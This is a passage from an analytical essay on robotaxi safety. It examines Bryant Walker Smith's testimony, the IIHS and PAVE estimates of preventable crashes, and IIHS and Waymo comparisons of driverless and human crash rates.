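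The investigators conceded that an alert human would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. They found no hardware or software failure, which suggests that the problem was what the designers had built the system to do. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that someone had decided a robotaxi could move after a side impact, possibly because of complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic. This is the shift of error "from driver to designer" that Smith had described ten years earlier. The crash disproves the premise that automation adds no errors of its own, though one crash does not show how often robotaxis crash.

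### Safer roads without robotaxis

The popular argument also makes automation look like the only remedy for human error. At the Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Smith said that other wealthy countries had reduced their road deaths over 15 years in which American deaths rose. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he said that driving in the United States is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia, and that he, as a South Carolinian, is ten times as likely to die in a crash as his friends in Britain. The tenfold comparison appears to be per person, so it may partly reflect how much South Carolinians drive. Smith added that these other countries do not have large fleets of automated vehicles.

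Canadians and Australians presumably make driving mistakes too. Their lower death rates suggest that a country can make such mistakes rarer or less deadly while people still drive. In his written answers, Smith, like Zipper, partly credited Europe's vehicle rules for its safer roads.

American history supports the same conclusion. Smith noted in 2017 that crashes killed more than 50,000 people a year in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when Americans drove less than half as far as they did in 2017. By then, crashes killed about 35,000 a year, so deaths per mile had fallen by roughly two-thirds or more even though humans were still driving. Smith cited an estimate that seatbelts, airbags and other required safety features saved nearly 28,000 lives in 2012.

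Smith told the senators that believing automated driving will be a panacea "virtually guarantees it won't be", because such confidence keeps people from seeing risks they do not expect and might even create. He compared this with the first cars, which people welcomed as cleaner than horses. A horse drops about 25 pounds of manure a day, and a car emits about the same weight of carbon dioxide.

Smith gives two recent examples from robotaxis in his written answers. After the Cruise crash, he assumed that every company would find a way to detect what was under its vehicles, but Waymo's robotaxis later killed a cat and then a dog in circumstances that suggested otherwise. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with its vehicles' requests for help, which contributed to gridlock. A federal advisory committee that Smith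 vice-chaired had warned about this kind of failure a year earlier.

He did not think such failures justified a ban. He testified that he would tell any community considering one that people should be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving".

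## What estimates and driving records show

Instead of a percentage about human error, Smith wanted crash counts, the miles behind them and the conditions in which the cars had driven. His 2012 minimum of 725,000 miles without a crash comes from the Poisson distribution, a formula for how often rare, independent events happen. A driver who averages one crash every 160,000 miles has this chance of covering that distance without one:

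e^(−725,000 ÷ 160,000) ≈ 0.011

By 2012 Google's cars had driven some 200,000 miles with "occasional" intervention by safety drivers. But Smith did not know when those drivers stepped in, or whether the cars had encountered a normal share of city streets, extreme weather and unusual events. When a safety driver brakes in time, the record omits a crash that the system might have had on its own. After the Associated Press reported several crashes involving automated vehicles in May 2015, Smith again asked, in *Automated Vehicle Crashes*, for details of the crashes, the test conditions and the situations in which test drivers intervened.

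### A third of crashes, or 72 percent

In 2020 automated cars had still driven few miles without a human driver, so researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, studied crashes that people had caused. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) sorts the drivers' errors in more than 5,000 cases from the crash causation survey into five types. The shares below are from Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*.

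| Type of error | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 24% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed | 17% |
| Planning and deciding | Driving too fast for the conditions, following too closely | 39% |
| Execution and performance | A wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |

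The shares add up to 113 percent because one crash can involve several types of error.

The researchers then imagined that every vehicle was automated, with perfect sensors and systems that never malfunctioned. They assumed that such vehicles would prevent crashes due only to sensing errors (23 percent) and those with an incapacitated driver (10 percent). Together these make up about a third of crashes, or 34 percent in most reports of the study. IIHS said the other two-thirds might still happen unless designers also put safety ahead of speed and convenience. Its example was the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The system eventually identified her at the roadside, but it did not predict that she would cross and did not manoeuvre correctly to avoid her.

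Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of automated driving companies and advocacy groups, objected the same day. In its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), PAVE pointed out that developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws, and said that the study attributed 38 percent of crashes to such behaviour. Adding this to the 34 percent gives 72 percent. In a blog post that Axios quoted, PAVE compared the IIHS assumption to "saying that a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". PAVE's statement also described the 34 percent as a share of road deaths, although the study had counted crashes, the same mistake officials had made with the 94 percent figure.

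Both numbers come from the same crash files, and they differ almost entirely because of assumptions about how the cars would be designed. IIHS estimated how many crashes better sensors and a sober driver would prevent if the car otherwise took the same risks as people. PAVE assumed that developers would not build such a car. That seems more realistic, and Waymo now says its cars are programmed to follow the speed limit. But the industry's 72 percent figure, which is still well below 94 percent, is also not a forecast. It assumes that obeying the law would prevent every crash in the second group and that no crash belongs to both groups, though some drunk drivers also speed.

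### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

By 2026, IIHS could study records of driverless cars on the road. Waymo's cars covered about 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and about 40 million in 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 with those of human drivers in the same four metropolitan areas.

The hard part was deciding which crashes to count. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, and until June 2025 the rule covered almost any contact, including minor scrapes. Human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police, so comparing the raw numbers would make robotaxis look far worse than they are.

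The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or did not involve the automated system, along with two that had too little information, which left 736. For each, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents. Of these, 89 involved Waymo, including 64 in which the car had no human driver on board.

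This judgement is subjective, but the researchers made choices unfavorable to Waymo, such as including every "maybe". They found signs of actual police involvement in only 68 percent of the "yes" cases and 42 percent of the "maybe" cases, so 64 is probably too high for a comparison with police records.

The human crash rate came from police-reported crashes in state databases, excluding those on interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, and human drivers had 4.06 per million over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower or, allowing for chance, between 60 and 75 percent lower.

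| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result is almost uninformative because it rests on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate. The San Francisco result may understate the benefit because the human figure covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city.

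The overall reduction does not depend much on the mix of cities. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each area and crashed at the local human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes, three times Waymo's 64.

Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, partly because 31 of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Only 6 of those 31 were in crashes that involved more than property damage, compared with 15 of the 33 cars with people inside. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias but also a possible benefit to the public, as long as robotaxis do not add much traffic.

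In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they ran into the back of human-driven vehicles, but this result is uncertain because the range allowing for chance runs from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often. The result does not suggest that Waymo's cars were hit more often because they brake in ways other drivers do not expect, which is a common worry about robotaxis.

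### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas through June 2026. The company reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. It also reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 percent fewer involving cyclists.

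In June, Waymo (2026) reported a 94 percent reduction in serious crashes, using data through March. The match with the old statistic is a coincidence and does not mean that automation removed exactly the crashes attributed to human error. The old statistic is a share of crashes that people had two decades ago, whereas Waymo's figure compares two crash rates. Waymo's figure was 92 percent for data through December 2025 and has since risen to 95 percent.

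The percentage changes easily because serious crashes are rare. The latest one implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones, so one more crash would lower it by almost two points. With only three crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, though even 85 percent would be a large improvement. Waymo also needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, so the count may rise as more reports arrive.

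The choice of human benchmark matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. Waymo corrects for injury crashes that people do not report, but this raises the rate by only about half. Most of the gap probably comes from location, because Waymo sensibly gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense areas have more crashes. Both comparisons show a large reduction in injury crashes, but this weighting helps explain why Waymo finds a 90 percent reduction while the IIHS numbers give about 76 percent.

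Smith had objected to comparisons with unassisted drivers in older cars. A study that Waymo cites, done with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, partly meets this objection by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims.

Waymo also argues that travel would have to grow by more than 80 percent to cancel the benefit, but this understates the growth required. At 18 percent of the human crash rate, cars could travel more than five times as far before injury crashes returned to their old number.

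### What a crash rate leaves open

These records show large reductions in crashes per mile for one operator in certain cities. Calculating those reductions does not require knowing what share of crashes involves human error.

That share may even stay high as the crash rate falls. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more. Another driver was presumably the main contributor in most of the other 54, which made up 84 percent of the total. An investigator using NHTSA's method would probably have assigned the critical reason to a human in most of those 54, even though Waymo's cars crashed about a third as often as human drivers.

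Other drivers also limit how far Waymo can improve. Almost half of the injury crashes in its latest data are between vehicles travelling one behind the other, where its reduction is 48 percent, compared with 96 percent at intersections. A robotaxi can avoid running a red light, but it can do little about a car that hits it from behind while it is stopped. Waymo's record therefore cannot settle the 2020 argument between IIHS and PAVE, which was about a world where every vehicle is automated.

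The results also do not extend to other companies. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. The researchers found 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars without a driver on board, and judged Cruise's car to be the main contributor in 6 and possibly in 3 more. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

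Even for Waymo, the comparisons exclude freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. Its mileage is close to the 300 million miles that Smith gave as the minimum for assessing fatal crashes, but he assumed that none would occur in that distance. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

### Trust before the miles exist

Smith responds to this shortage of evidence by judging the company. In *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, Smith (2019) told his audience to "[f]ocus less on technologies" and more on the companies behind them, because he considers those companies the drivers. In his February 2026 testimony, he called a company's trustworthiness the best proxy for the safety of its vehicles. He reasoned that evaluating an automated vehicle after a crash is possible if the data are credible, but establishing its safety beforehand is much harder.

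Smith says companies should explain what they are doing, why they believe it is reasonably safe and why the public can believe them. They should market only what they believe to be safe, admit limits and failures, and supervise their vehicles for as long as the vehicles are on the road. When something goes wrong, they should repair the harm promptly and publicly, without forcing victims into arbitration or buying their silence. He also says they must let others check their data, which must include failures.

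Smith gives examples of companies falling short. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the fatal 2019 crash. It acknowledged having the data on its servers only after an independent expert recovered them from the car. Smith gave Waymo credit for explaining publicly what went wrong in the San Francisco power cut. But he noted that the company wrote of "an event of this magnitude" when the cut affected only part of one city, and a large earthquake would be far worse.

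A test of trustworthiness may be almost as hard to apply in advance as a test of safety, because outsiders often discover a company's dishonesty only after a crash, as they did with Tesla and Cruise.

Waymo's record weakens the need to use a company's character as a proxy, at least for Waymo. *How Self-Driving Car Makers Measure Their Own Progress*, an undated press article listed by Stanford CIS, reports Smith's view that no company was likely to drive enough miles to prove statistically that its system was as capable as a human. Waymo has now driven enough to prove this for injury crashes on city streets, where its crash rate is better evidence than any judgement of the company's character.

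The proxy still matters for a company with few miles, and for Waymo when it starts driving on freeways or in snow, or switches to substantially different software. A good average is also weak evidence about rare events that could disable a whole fleet at once. The record depends partly on trust, because IIHS took the mileage from Waymo and relied on the companies' own accounts of their crashes, nearly all of them partly redacted. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report its miles by month and location, and to stop companies from redacting an account completely.
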